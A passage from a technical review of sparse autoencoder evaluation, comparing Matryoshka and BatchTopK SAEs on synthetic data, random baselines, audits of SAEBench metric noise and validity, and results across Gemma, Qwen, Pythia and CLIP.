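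The best L0 for an SAE need not equal the true L0 either. The larger dataset has 34 active features on average, but an SAE with 4,096 latents can represent only a quarter of the features individually, so fewer than 34 of the features it represents will be active on a typical input.

The true L0 is unknown for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents. Mixing features makes latents more alike, and in the 50-feature experiment this average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen by this method matched the one with the best sparse probing results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. If they are right, many frontier plots cover the range of L0 where the ranking is least reliable.

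These experiments used BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, so they do not show how a Matryoshka SAE responds to a wrong L0. But the two-feature example suggests that nesting does not remove the problem.

### Independent features without a hierarchy

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on data with 3,200 features, each with a random direction in 100 dimensions. The features were active independently of each other, so the data had no hierarchy or correlation. An average of 20 were active at once. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data.

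In one version of the data, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as the team expects in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. The Matryoshka SAE found slightly more medium-frequency features than the others but missed some of the most common ones.

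The uneven feature frequencies help explain how an SAE can reconstruct much of its input while recovering few of the true features. In the team's distribution, the most common 7–9% of features make up 50–60% of all feature occurrences, and the rarer half make up less than 1%. An SAE can therefore leave out most features with little increase in squared error.

But frequency can't be the whole explanation. If the 43% of features that TopK recovered were the most common ones, they would account for nearly all occurrences, yet TopK explained no more variance than the other designs. The others must have reconstructed equally well using directions other than the true ones. Here the frontier doesn't separate the designs at all, whereas with Matching Pursuit it reversed their order.

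The team attributes TopK's success to its fixed number of active latents per input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They also tested TopK on Gemma 2 2B, where it showed no comparable advantage over their random baselines, and concluded that its success was an artefact of the simple data. The Matryoshka SAE's failure on the same data may likewise not carry over to real language models.

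The directions are also unusually crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the average feature has a similarity of about 0.36 with its nearest neighbour, more than twice the 0.15 that *SynthSAEBench* estimates for a billion features in a Gemma-sized model. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, because real features are correlated, but it could also be easier, because real features may overlap less. The 7–9% figure is good evidence that high variance explained does not guarantee recovery, but it is a poor estimate of how much SAEs recover from language models.

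### Random baselines on real activations

To test real models, where the true features are unknown, the same team compared trained SAEs with versions that were partly random. If a score reflects learned features, fixing half of the SAE at random values should lower it sharply. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay at random values, and the encoder learns as usual.
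- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay at random values, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table gives scores, averaged over three seeds, for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. The frozen decoder's random directions follow the spread of the model's real activations.

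| BatchTopK SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current metrics can't be used to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

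"Match" is too strong for several of these results. In the table, the soft-frozen decoder equals the trained SAE only on RAVEL, the frozen decoder comes close only on one-latent probing, and the frozen encoder falls short on every score. The baselines are also less random than they sound. With a frozen decoder, the encoder is still trained, and sparse probing uses only the encoder's output, so a good probing score is not surprising. The frozen encoder is a harder test for probing. It scores 0.64 with one latent, about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues obtained from single entries of the activation vector.

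The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any feature, far more than chance would give in 2,304 dimensions. But the team also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 to a feature, and the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68 and the one-latent probing score to 0.64. This result is better evidence than the 0.8 result that these two tests do not require accurate directions.

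Variance explained distinguished the trained SAEs from the baselines most reliably. Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, on one-latent probing in 21, and on RAVEL in 20. The frontier is therefore better than two of its possible replacements at detecting an SAE with random parts, even though it cannot identify the SAE whose features best match the true ones.

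The real-model experiments covered BatchTopK, JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK SAEs, but not Matryoshka SAEs. They cast doubt on what the Matryoshka SAE's leads in sparse probing and RAVEL mean. They do not directly address its much larger lead in absorption, because the team did not measure absorption.

### Linear features and a chosen hierarchy

All these datasets assume that each feature is a single direction and that activations are sums of such directions. Some language model features may not fit this description, in which case no single latent could match them. *SynthSAEBench* acknowledges this and adds that nobody knows how many features, how much correlation or how deep a hierarchy would be realistic.

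They defend their benchmark as a minimum test, arguing that an SAE that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model. By this argument, failing the benchmark is stronger evidence than passing it. Matching Pursuit's poor recovery is therefore a serious warning, but the Matryoshka SAE's good recovery only shows that nesting can work when features have this structure.

The choice of hierarchy matters most for the Matryoshka SAE. In the standard *SynthSAEBench* data, the 5,504 features outside the trees are the rarest, so the 4,096 most common features, which the SAEs are most likely to learn, all belong to trees. The top three levels of the trees contain 128, 512 and 2,048 features, exactly the sizes of the Matryoshka SAE's first three prefixes. Real features are unlikely to match the prefixes this closely. The Matryoshka SAE also recovered features better than the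 other SAEs when the trees were deeper and had only two children per parent, so its lead does not depend on an exact match. However, those trees still have 128 roots, the same number as the first prefix.

On Korznikov and colleagues' data, which has no hierarchy, the Matryoshka SAE recovered no more features than BatchTopK. We would expect this if nesting helps mainly by preventing absorption, since specific latents have no general features to absorb when the features are independent. But the two datasets also differ in overlap, feature frequencies and dictionary size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hierarchy. Researchers can use the *SynthSAEBench* toolkit to remove the trees and keep everything else the same, but the paper itself varies only the trees' depth and branching.

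## Audits of the downstream metrics

The case against ranking SAEs by the frontier depends on other metrics, mainly those in SAEBench, and a poor metric could give the Matryoshka SAE a high score it doesn't deserve. In May 2026 David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published an audit of its tests, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He examined sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability and sae-probes. The last is a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each classifier more carefully. He recommends dropping SCR and TPP, two of the five metrics on which the Matryoshka SAE came first.

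### Repeated runs on one SAE

Many SAEBench tests depend on random choices, such as which latents to describe. To measure the effect, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE and changed only the random seed, so any spread in the scores is noise from the test. He used a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope with 65,536 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the same layer as in the main Matryoshka comparisons.

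He then calculated how much the scores of two SAEs, with one run each, must differ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of s, the difference has to exceed 2.78 × s√2, or 3.93s. The table applies this formula to the main settings. The thresholds for SCR with 20 deletions and for TPP with 10 and 20 are derived from his standard deviations, as his paper does not report them.

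| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 deletions | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 20 deletions | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 deletions | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
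| TPP, 10 deletions | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 20 deletions | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| TPP, 500 deletions | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

TPP is the least usable at small numbers of deletions. With 20 deletions, the setting in SAEBench's main results, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score, so one SAE could score twice as high as another without the difference being reliable. Researchers still report such scores. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), which appeared three months after the audit, tests whether SAEs still work after half of a language model's weights are removed. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, its TPP scores with ten deletions are 0.025 for the intact model and between 0.013 and 0.032 for three pruning methods. These scores differ by at most 0.02, about half the smallest reliable difference.

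RAVEL has low noise because variations in its cause and isolation scores cancel out. These scores vary by 0.019 and 0.018 between runs, but their average varies by only 0.001. A run that changes the intended attribute more often must therefore also disturb the other attributes more.

Chanin repeated the exercise on a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, which allows a comparison between widths. On sparse probing at k = 1, the narrower SAE scores 0.756 and the wider one 0.722, a gap almost equal to the threshold. On sae-probes, which covers more concepts, both score 0.763, so the wider SAE no longer appears worse.

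The wider SAE still scores lower on SCR with 20 deletions, at 0.263 compared with 0.363 for the narrower one, a gap of about three times the threshold. But it reaches 0.349 with 50 deletions and 0.364 with 100, so deleting the same share of latents from each, 20 from the narrower SAE and 80 from the wider, would give about the same score. This suggests that the wider SAE spreads gender or sentiment over about four times as many latents, and that deleting them all removes the concept about as well as in the narrower SAE. The two SAEs may differ in L0, so the comparison is only approximate.

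### Correlation with known features

A metric can give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin built versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR for the *SynthSAEBench* data and compared their scores with how well 35 SAEs had recovered the true features. The 92 probing tasks test whether a given feature, or a combination of two or three, is active. The combinations imitate human concepts that do not match a single feature, such as "the letter L", which can be capital or lowercase.

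The table gives the rank correlation between each test and MCC, where 1 means they order the SAEs identically and −1 means they order them in reverse. The three columns are for k = 1, 4 and 16 in sparse probing, and for 10, 100 and 500 deletions in TPP and SCR.

| Test | k = 1, or 10 deletions | k = 4, or 100 deletions | k = 16, or 500 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
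| Sparse probing, combinations | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With ten deletions, TPP is unrelated to MCC and correlates at −0.69 with F1. It correlates more strongly with MCC (+0.42) on tasks about features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, where a good test should show no correlation. These results and the noise are enough reason to ignore small TPP differences.

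The evidence on SCR is more mixed. Chanin also tested a perfect SAE, whose latents match the 4,096 most common features exactly. With ten deletions, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, possibly because a perfect SAE needs only a few deletions to remove an unwanted feature, and the rest destroy information the classifier could have used. With 500 deletions, the test removes an eighth of the dictionary, and the better SAEs score worse.

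SCR with ten deletions correlates with MCC about as well as sparse probing does at k = 1. It cannot identify the best SAE, but it usually gives better SAEs higher scores. The correlation stays positive up to 20 deletions and falls to −0.31 at 50. These results are a good reason to avoid SCR with many deletions, but a weaker reason to discard it at the setting Karvonen and colleagues use for their main results.

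Chanin also argues that SCR is fragile. On three variants of the synthetic data, its correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90, when feature strengths varied more, to −0.10, when features were active more often. However, each figure comes from only five trained SAEs, and two unrelated rankings of five items have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, nearly half the time. Sparse probing's correlation with MCC ranged just as widely on the same variants, from 0.00 to +1.00. Chanin attributes the 0.00 to an irregular relation between MCC and L0, not to a fault in the test. These ranges are therefore poor evidence for preferring one test to the other. A more specific concern is that SCR is sensitive to its own settings. Training its classifier in batches of 64 instead of 16 lowered SCR's correlation with MCC from +0.79 to +0.54.

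Sparse probing can identify a bad SAE but cannot distinguish between good ones, because its scores saturate. At k = 16, accuracy on single features exceeds 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although their MCCs differ widely.

All these correlations also pool SAEs of different designs and different L0. A test's scores could correlate well with MCC just because both vary with L0, and the test could still rank the designs wrongly at equal L0, which is the comparison that matters for nesting.

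### Shuffling the decoder

In another check, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE. Each latent still fires on the same inputs but adds another latent's direction, so the reconstruction is useless. He also built an SAE with random weights and the same L0. The scores in the table are for the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, with k = 5 for the two probing tests and ten deletions for SCR and TPP. Some tests used fewer datasets than usual, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful.

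| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Both probing tests and automated interpretability use only the encoder's output, so they cannot detect a ruined decoder. RAVEL and SCR can detect one, and TPP probably can too. However, TPP's score on the original SAE varied by 0.029 between runs, so its fall from 0.046 to 0.004 is not conclusive by the audit's own standard.

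Absorption changes when a latent fires, so a probing test can in principle detect it. Hedging mostly changes a latent's direction, so the tilted parent in the two-feature example would get a perfect probing score. If a researcher followed the audit's advice and dropped SCR and TPP, RAVEL would be the only recommended downstream test left that depends on the decoder. Korznikov and colleagues used random baselines to show that even RAVEL does not check directions precisely. Squared error depends on every direction the SAE uses, which is one reason to keep it.

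### Scores that fall during training

Chanin trained a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 50, and another pair at an L0 of 100, all with 32,768 latents. He trained each on 1.5 billion tokens, three times as many as were used for SAEBench's own SAEs, and tested them at checkpoints. Squared error, both probing tests, automated interpretability and RAVEL's combined score improved steadily during training.

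With 500 deletions, SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs. With ten deletions, TPP rose for all four, but the change in SCR depended on the SAE's design. SCR fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens for the two BatchTopK SAEs and rose by 0.005 for the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50.

Chanin treats a score that falls during training as a fault in the metric, because training should improve an SAE. This is convincing for 500 deletions, where both designs decline and SCR also ranked SAEs in reverse on the synthetic data. It is less convincing for ten deletions. Training lowers reconstruction error at a fixed sparsity, which in the two-feature example pushes an ordinary SAE towards absorption. A BatchTopK SAE may therefore really get worse at isolating gender as it trains, and nesting should prevent this. Treating the decline as an error assumes that a lower loss means better features, which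 is the point in dispute. The audit did not measure absorption at the same checkpoints, which would have tested this explanation.

Whatever the cause, the length of training affects the comparison. At an L0 of 50, the SCR gap between the two designs shifts in the Matryoshka SAE's favour by 0.07 per billion training tokens, more than twice the smallest reliable difference.

### Rechecking the Matryoshka gains

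SAEBench and the Matryoshka paper plot the scores for sparse probing, SCR and TPP but don't list the values. Checking how much of the Matryoshka SAE's lead over BatchTopK remains after applying these thresholds therefore has to rely on the margins given in their text.

Karvonen and colleagues report a 30 to 40 per cent advantage for hierarchical designs on SCR. The Gemma Scope SAE with 65,536 latents scored 0.263 with 20 deletions. If BatchTopK scores about the same, that advantage is 0.08 to 0.11, roughly three times the threshold of 0.031. It would fall below the threshold only if BatchTopK scored less than about 0.10. If the reported figures are percentage points, the advantage is larger still. It is therefore unlikely to be noise in the test, but SCR does not rank a perfect SAE first, so a higher score is not always better.

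Bussmann and colleagues report that the Matryoshka SAE has a considerable lead over BatchTopK on TPP, but they give no figure. With 20 deletions, the lead in a single comparison would have to reach 0.063 to be distinguishable from noise. On a base of 0.045, the Matryoshka SAE would have to score well over twice as high as BatchTopK. A lead of 30 to 40 per cent, like the one on SCR, would be less than 0.02 and therefore within the noise.

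Sparse probing has a threshold of 0.035, and Karvonen and colleagues say that all the designs' scores fall within a narrow range, so a lead at any single L0 may be noise. However, Bussmann and colleagues found the Matryoshka SAE ahead of BatchTopK at all five L0 values, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if each comparison were a coin toss. Averaging over five independent comparisons also lowers the threshold to about 0.016 for sparse probing and 0.028 for TPP. The consistency makes a small gain on probing plausible, but the team found none in an earlier experiment at another layer.

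The 113-dataset test could settle the question because its threshold is almost nine times smaller. Chanin reports that it distinguishes his four SAEs well throughout training, but he does not say in his written results which design scores higher. The separation alone is therefore not evidence for nesting.

| Test | Reported lead over BatchTopK | Smallest reliable difference | Does the lead exceed it? |
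|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 20 deletions | 30–40%, or about 0.08–0.11 | 0.031 | Very probably |
| TPP, 20 deletions | "Considerably better" | 0.063 | Not established |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | Ahead at five L0 values, within a narrow range | 0.035 | Doubtful at any one L0 |

The thresholds may be too strict because they assume that each SAE's test uses its own random choices, but Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench to be deterministic. If two SAEs are tested on the same texts with the same random seed, part of the noise is common to both and cancels out when their scores are compared.

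These thresholds are too lenient in another respect, because they account for noise in testing but not in training. A claim about designs has to hold across more than one trained SAE of each design. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) ran the 113-dataset sae-probes test on SAEs trained from five different seeds. For one configuration, the standard deviation was 0.004 at k = 1, four times the audit's figure for repeated tests of one SAE. On RAVEL it was 0.009, nine times the audit's figure. Under the same formula, a lead would have to be about 0.016 on sae-probes and 0.035 on RAVEL. The Matryoshka SAE's lead on RAVEL might be smaller than that.

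The ten-seed experiment in *Feature Hedging* is the comparison least exposed to both kinds of noise. Its results on TPP and sparse probing support using some nesting, though not necessarily the equal weights of the standard Matryoshka SAE.

### Absorption

Chanin omits absorption from the audit because the metric is meant to diagnose one specific failure, not to measure general quality. The audit therefore does not cover the Matryoshka SAE's largest gain, the 0.44 gap in absorption rate that Bussmann and colleagues measured at an L0 of 40.

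Noise is still very unlikely to explain a gap that large. By the audit's formula, the test's standard deviation would have to be at least 0.11, five times that of the noisiest test on the same-sized Gemma Scope SAE. The score might be less stable than it looks, because the test depends on which latents are selected as each letter's main ones, and a small change in a classifier's F1 can add or remove a latent. But noise that large would probably have produced erratic scores across the L0 values, layers and dictionary sizes that researchers have tried.

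The validity of the absorption score is more uncertain. Nobody has run the audit's second check on it, which tests whether SAEs with lower scores recover known features better. The *SynthSAEBench* data would allow this, because its trees specify exactly when each parent should be active. The variant with stopped gradients showed that lower absorption is not always better overall. Nesting also penalises absorption almost directly, so a low rate shows that the loss works as intended, but not that the dictionary is better for other purposes.

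Accepting all of the audit's advice reduces the Matryoshka SAE's five wins to a very large gain on absorption, a lead of uncertain size on RAVEL and a possible small gain on probing. Its better recovery of synthetic features is unaffected because that result does not depend on SAEBench.

### Precision and validity

The same audit offers some support for using the frontier. Chanin measured how well each metric distinguished his four long-trained SAEs by dividing the spread between their average scores by the typical fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. This ratio was 14.2 for both squared error and variance explained, and 8.4 for the measure based on next-token loss. The best downstream test was sae-probes (5.4 to 6.6), followed by sparse probing at k = 1 (4.2), SCR with up to 20 deletions (3.5 to 3.9), RAVEL (2.6) and automated interpretability (1.8).

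Part of this advantage comes from the choice of SAEs. Two have an L0 of 50 and two have an L0 of 100. Squared error falls as L0 rises in any design, so a large ratio may partly reflect the difference in sparsity.

But squared error also did best when L0 was fixed. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 100, using three seeds for each. At each training step, the variants used one, two, three or four randomly chosen inner prefixes, along with the full dictionary. In all three seeds, reconstruction was best with one inner prefix and got worse with each additional one.

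Only seven of the 34 scores he examined differed clearly between the variants: squared error, variance explained, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, the share of latents that still fire, sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL. Among the scores that did not, the choice of variant accounted for 5% of the variation in sparse probing at k = 1, and the training seed for 71%. For SCR with 20 deletions, the figures were 15% and 68%. The variant accounted for only 16% of the variation in next-token loss. The sparsity–reconstruction frontier therefore distinguishes variants more precisely when it plots variance explained than when it plots loss recovered.

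A researcher using these metrics to choose the number of prefixes would see that each extra prefix clearly worsens reconstruction and brings hardly any benefit, and would probably choose the weakest nesting. This would be a mistake if the benefit exists but the tests are too noisy to detect it. In sae-probes, the most reliable downstream test, two inner prefixes scored highest at k = 5 in all three seeds, while squared error was always lowest with one. This is only weak evidence of a benefit, because the same variant would score highest in all three seeds by chance one time in 16.

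A measure is precise if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures the right thing. The number of latents in an SAE is precise, but nobody would rank SAEs by it. In the two-feature example, squared error has no noise but still ranks the absorbed dictionary higher. It also ranked mixed latents above the true features in *Sparse but Wrong*, and more runs would not have corrected either ranking.

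Repeated runs help when a test is valid but noisy. With five runs per SAE, the smallest reliable difference on SCR with 20 deletions falls from 0.031 to about 0.012. The audit's suggested multipliers for the standard deviation are 1.6 for three runs and 1.0 for five, but its formula gives about 2.3 and 1.5. Repeating the test does not remove training noise; that requires training more SAEs.

The audit gives a coefficient of +0.70 for how well sparse probing tracks MCC, but none for squared error, which would be a useful comparison. Across L0 values, better reconstruction might well go with higher MCC, because reconstruction improves with L0 while MCC rises slightly or stays level. Between designs, the relation is probably much weaker, since Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct best but recover features poorly.

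### Do the metrics agree with one another?

Agreement between several imperfect metrics could make up for their individual faults. Chanin compared how each pair of metrics ranked the SAEs, leaving out metrics whose signal was smaller than their noise. The average rank correlation was +0.44 for the four BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. For the four Matryoshka variants it was +0.08, so one metric's ranking gave almost no information about another's. Even within sparse probing, the rankings at k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4.

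The +0.44 correlation overstates the agreement between independent tests. The 30 metrics behind it include the same tests at several settings, and the difference in L0 affects many of them at once. Also, with only four SAEs in each group, a single swap in a ranking changes the correlation considerably.

Much of the audit has similar limits. Its training experiments use one language model, and each of the four long-trained SAEs comes from a single seed. The Matryoshka variants were trained on only 300 million tokens and may still have been improving when training stopped. All the evidence on validity comes from one family of synthetic data, which cannot test RAVEL or automated interpretability because it contains no text. The noise measurements are better supported, because Chanin repeated them on four SAEs from Gemma 2 2B, GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B and found a similar pattern, though some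 standard deviations differed by a factor of about two.

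## Results from other models, newer architectures and supervised baselines

Nearly all the language-model evidence for nesting so far comes from Gemma 2 2B. If the tradeoff between reconstruction and cleaner concepts is general, it should also appear in other models. A newer architecture that avoids the tradeoff would show that the worse reconstruction comes from one training method and isn't necessary for good features. Neither result would show whether a Matryoshka SAE is worth using on a real task, where the alternative may be a method that doesn't use an SAE.

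### Gemma again, Qwen and Pythia

Ghosh and colleagues trained both BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs while studying how much data SAEs need. They used SAEBench's training code and tests, but trained on different text and added Qwen3-8B, a larger open model from Alibaba. Unlike the two 2025 papers, they list the scores. The table shows scores for SAEs with 65,536 latents, a target L0 of 80 and 500 million training tokens. SCR and TPP are measured by deleting 20 latents, and sparse probing uses one latent.

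| Model and design | Loss recovered | Absorption | SCR | TPP | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 0.990 | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.019 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka | 0.987 | 0.020 | 0.433 | 0.091 | 0.782 |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 0.989 | 0.120 | 0.180 | 0.247 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-8B, Matryoshka | 0.984 | 0.026 | 0.372 | 0.314 | 0.705 |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 0.961 | 0.218 | −0.061 | 0.224 | 0.684 |
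| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 0.958 | 0.050 | −0.154 | 0.228 | 0.706 |

On Qwen, the Matryoshka SAE again recovers slightly less of the loss than the BatchTopK SAE, but it shows far less feature absorption and scores better on SCR, TPP and sparse probing. A second pair of Qwen SAEs with a target L0 of 160 shows the same pattern, with an SCR of 0.323 for Matryoshka and −0.012 for BatchTopK.

These figures also support the leads that Chanin's audit put in doubt. The two designs can be compared four times on Gemma (two widths, each at two sparsities) and twice on Qwen (two sparsities). The Matryoshka SAE leads on TPP by at least 0.067 in all six comparisons, above the audit's threshold of 0.063. It leads on SCR by at least 0.105, more than three times the threshold for that metric. Its lead on sparse probing exceeds the threshold of 0.035 in five of the six. Any one of these gaps could mislead,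 because each SAE is a single training run and the thresholds come from tests on Gemma, but six gaps in the same direction are much stronger evidence.

The Matryoshka SAE's advantage on RAVEL does not replicate as well. On Gemma, the Matryoshka SAE is behind BatchTopK by 0.013 and 0.009 with 16,384 latents and ahead by 0.023 and 0.005 with 65,536. Differences between training seeds could account for all four gaps. RAVEL came closest of the tests to showing that the language model uses the features a Matryoshka SAE finds, so the lack of a clear advantage here weakens the broader claim that nesting finds more meaningful features.

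The benefit of Matryoshka SAEs mostly disappears on Pythia-160M, as it did for SCR in SAEBench. They still have lower absorption than BatchTopK SAEs in three of the four comparisons, but their leads on TPP are 0.03 or less, and the probing results are mixed. SCR is negative for every one of these SAEs of both designs, which means that deleting the "gender" latents made the biased classifier worse. SCR therefore can't be used to rank the two designs here.

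Pythia's small size may not be the only reason. The SAEs in the table had a target L0 of 80 but reached about 270 when tested, more than a third of the number of dimensions in Pythia's activations. The Matryoshka SAE's advantage also fades on Gemma above an L0 of 200.

### More training data, worse separation

Chanin treated the fall in BatchTopK's SCR during training as a fault in the test, but an ordinary SAE may really get worse at isolating concepts while its reconstruction improves. Ghosh and colleagues' tables allow a partial check because they include SAEs trained on random samples of 5 million tokens as well as on the full 500 million. All the SAEs below have 65,536 latents.

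| SAE and target L0 | Loss recovered, 5M → 500M | Absorption, 5M → 500M | SCR, 5M → 500M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BatchTopK, 80 | 0.980 → 0.990 | 0.101 → 0.250 | 0.330 → 0.261 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka, 80 | 0.975 → 0.987 | 0.075 → 0.020 | 0.399 → 0.433 |
| Gemma, BatchTopK, 160 | 0.987 → 0.992 | 0.095 → 0.077 | 0.337 → 0.202 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka, 160 | 0.984 → 0.992 | 0.051 → 0.014 | 0.368 → 0.352 |
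| Qwen, BatchTopK, 80 | 0.984 → 0.989 | 0.026 → 0.120 | 0.282 → 0.180 |
| Qwen, Matryoshka, 80 | 0.980 → 0.984 | 0.018 → 0.026 | 0.290 → 0.372 |
| Qwen, BatchTopK, 160 | 0.987 → 0.991 | 0.053 → 0.129 | 0.273 → −0.012 |
| Qwen, Matryoshka, 160 | 0.986 → 0.989 | 0.095 → 0.021 | 0.334 → 0.323 |

Reconstruction improves with data in all eight rows. SCR falls for all four BatchTopK SAEs, by between 0.07 and 0.29, while the Matryoshka SAEs either improve or barely change. Absorption rises for three of the four BatchTopK SAEs. We would expect this pattern if minimising only the final error encourages absorption in a wide dictionary and nesting counteracts it. The exception is Gemma at an L0 of 160, where BatchTopK's SCR falls without a rise in absorption, so first-letter absorption cannot fully explain the falls in SCR. In the narrower Gemma dictionaries, BatchTopK's SCR hardly changes.

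This result is a bigger problem for choosing SAEs by reconstruction than a comparison between designs would be, because the runs have the same design, width and target sparsity, and the one with better reconstruction still has worse SCR.

### Probing small models and image models

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, ran the 113 probing tasks of sae-probes on Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small. They ran a similar test with six image datasets on two vision models, Meta's DINOv2 and OpenAI's CLIP, which maps images and captions into a shared space. All the dictionaries have 12,288 latents and an L0 of about 128, and each score is an average over three training seeds. The language scores are areas under the ROC curve and the image scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, so the two groups aren't comparable.

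| Model | BatchTopK, one latent | Matryoshka, one latent | BatchTopK, five latents | Matryoshka, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| CLIP | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| DINOv2 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The Matryoshka SAE is behind in every column. On the language models the gap is 0.01, some of which may be rounding, so nesting made no useful difference there. On CLIP the gap is too large to come from variation between seeds, which has a standard deviation of at most 0.01.

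This and the Pythia results above suggest that the probing gain depends on the language model. It appears on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B but not on two models with fewer than 200 million parameters. Small models may represent broad concepts too weakly for any dictionary to isolate them, as Karvonen and colleagues argued for SCR. The CLIP result needs another explanation. Perhaps image labels tend to be narrow categories, which a specialised latent identifies better than a general one, but nobody has tested this.

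A different problem with dictionary width does carry over to images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched the latents of SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2 with human-labelled attributes, such as a bird's striped belly. They let several latents jointly match one attribute, in case the SAE had split it. They then made pairs of images that differ in a single attribute and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off as they should.

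Larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but their latents could respond less reliably when the attribute changed. The researchers recommend moderate sizes. This tradeoff resembles SAEBench's finding that wider SAEs reconstruct better but do worse on several tests of isolation. It supports the view that width also causes problems outside language. Nesting is meant to fix these problems, but this result doesn't show that it does so in images.

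### A different kind of nesting in CLIP

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) reports that its Matryoshka SAE has a better sparsity–reconstruction frontier than ReLU and TopK SAEs on CLIP. This seems to contradict the trade-off between reconstruction and downstream scores, but Zaigrajew and colleagues use the name for a different method from that of Bussmann and colleagues. Bussmann and colleagues nest the dictionary, so the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct every input without the rest. Zaigrajew and colleagues instead vary how many active latents are kept. For each input, their loss adds up the errors from keeping only the strongest latent, the strongest two, four, eight and so on. Any latent in the dictionary can be among the strongest, so no fixed group has to be general enough to reconstruct every input.

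In the two-feature example, a parent feature p occurs alone on 15% of inputs and together with its child c on 5%. Suppose the loss is the sum of the error with one active latent and the error with two.

With the faithful dictionary, keeping one latent on p + c leaves out either p or c, so the average error is 0.05. Keeping both leaves no error, so the sum is 0.05. The absorbed dictionary has a latent for p + c that reconstructs the input perfectly by itself, so its sum is zero. In this example, nesting the number of active latents therefore rewards absorption, whereas nesting the dictionary penalised it.

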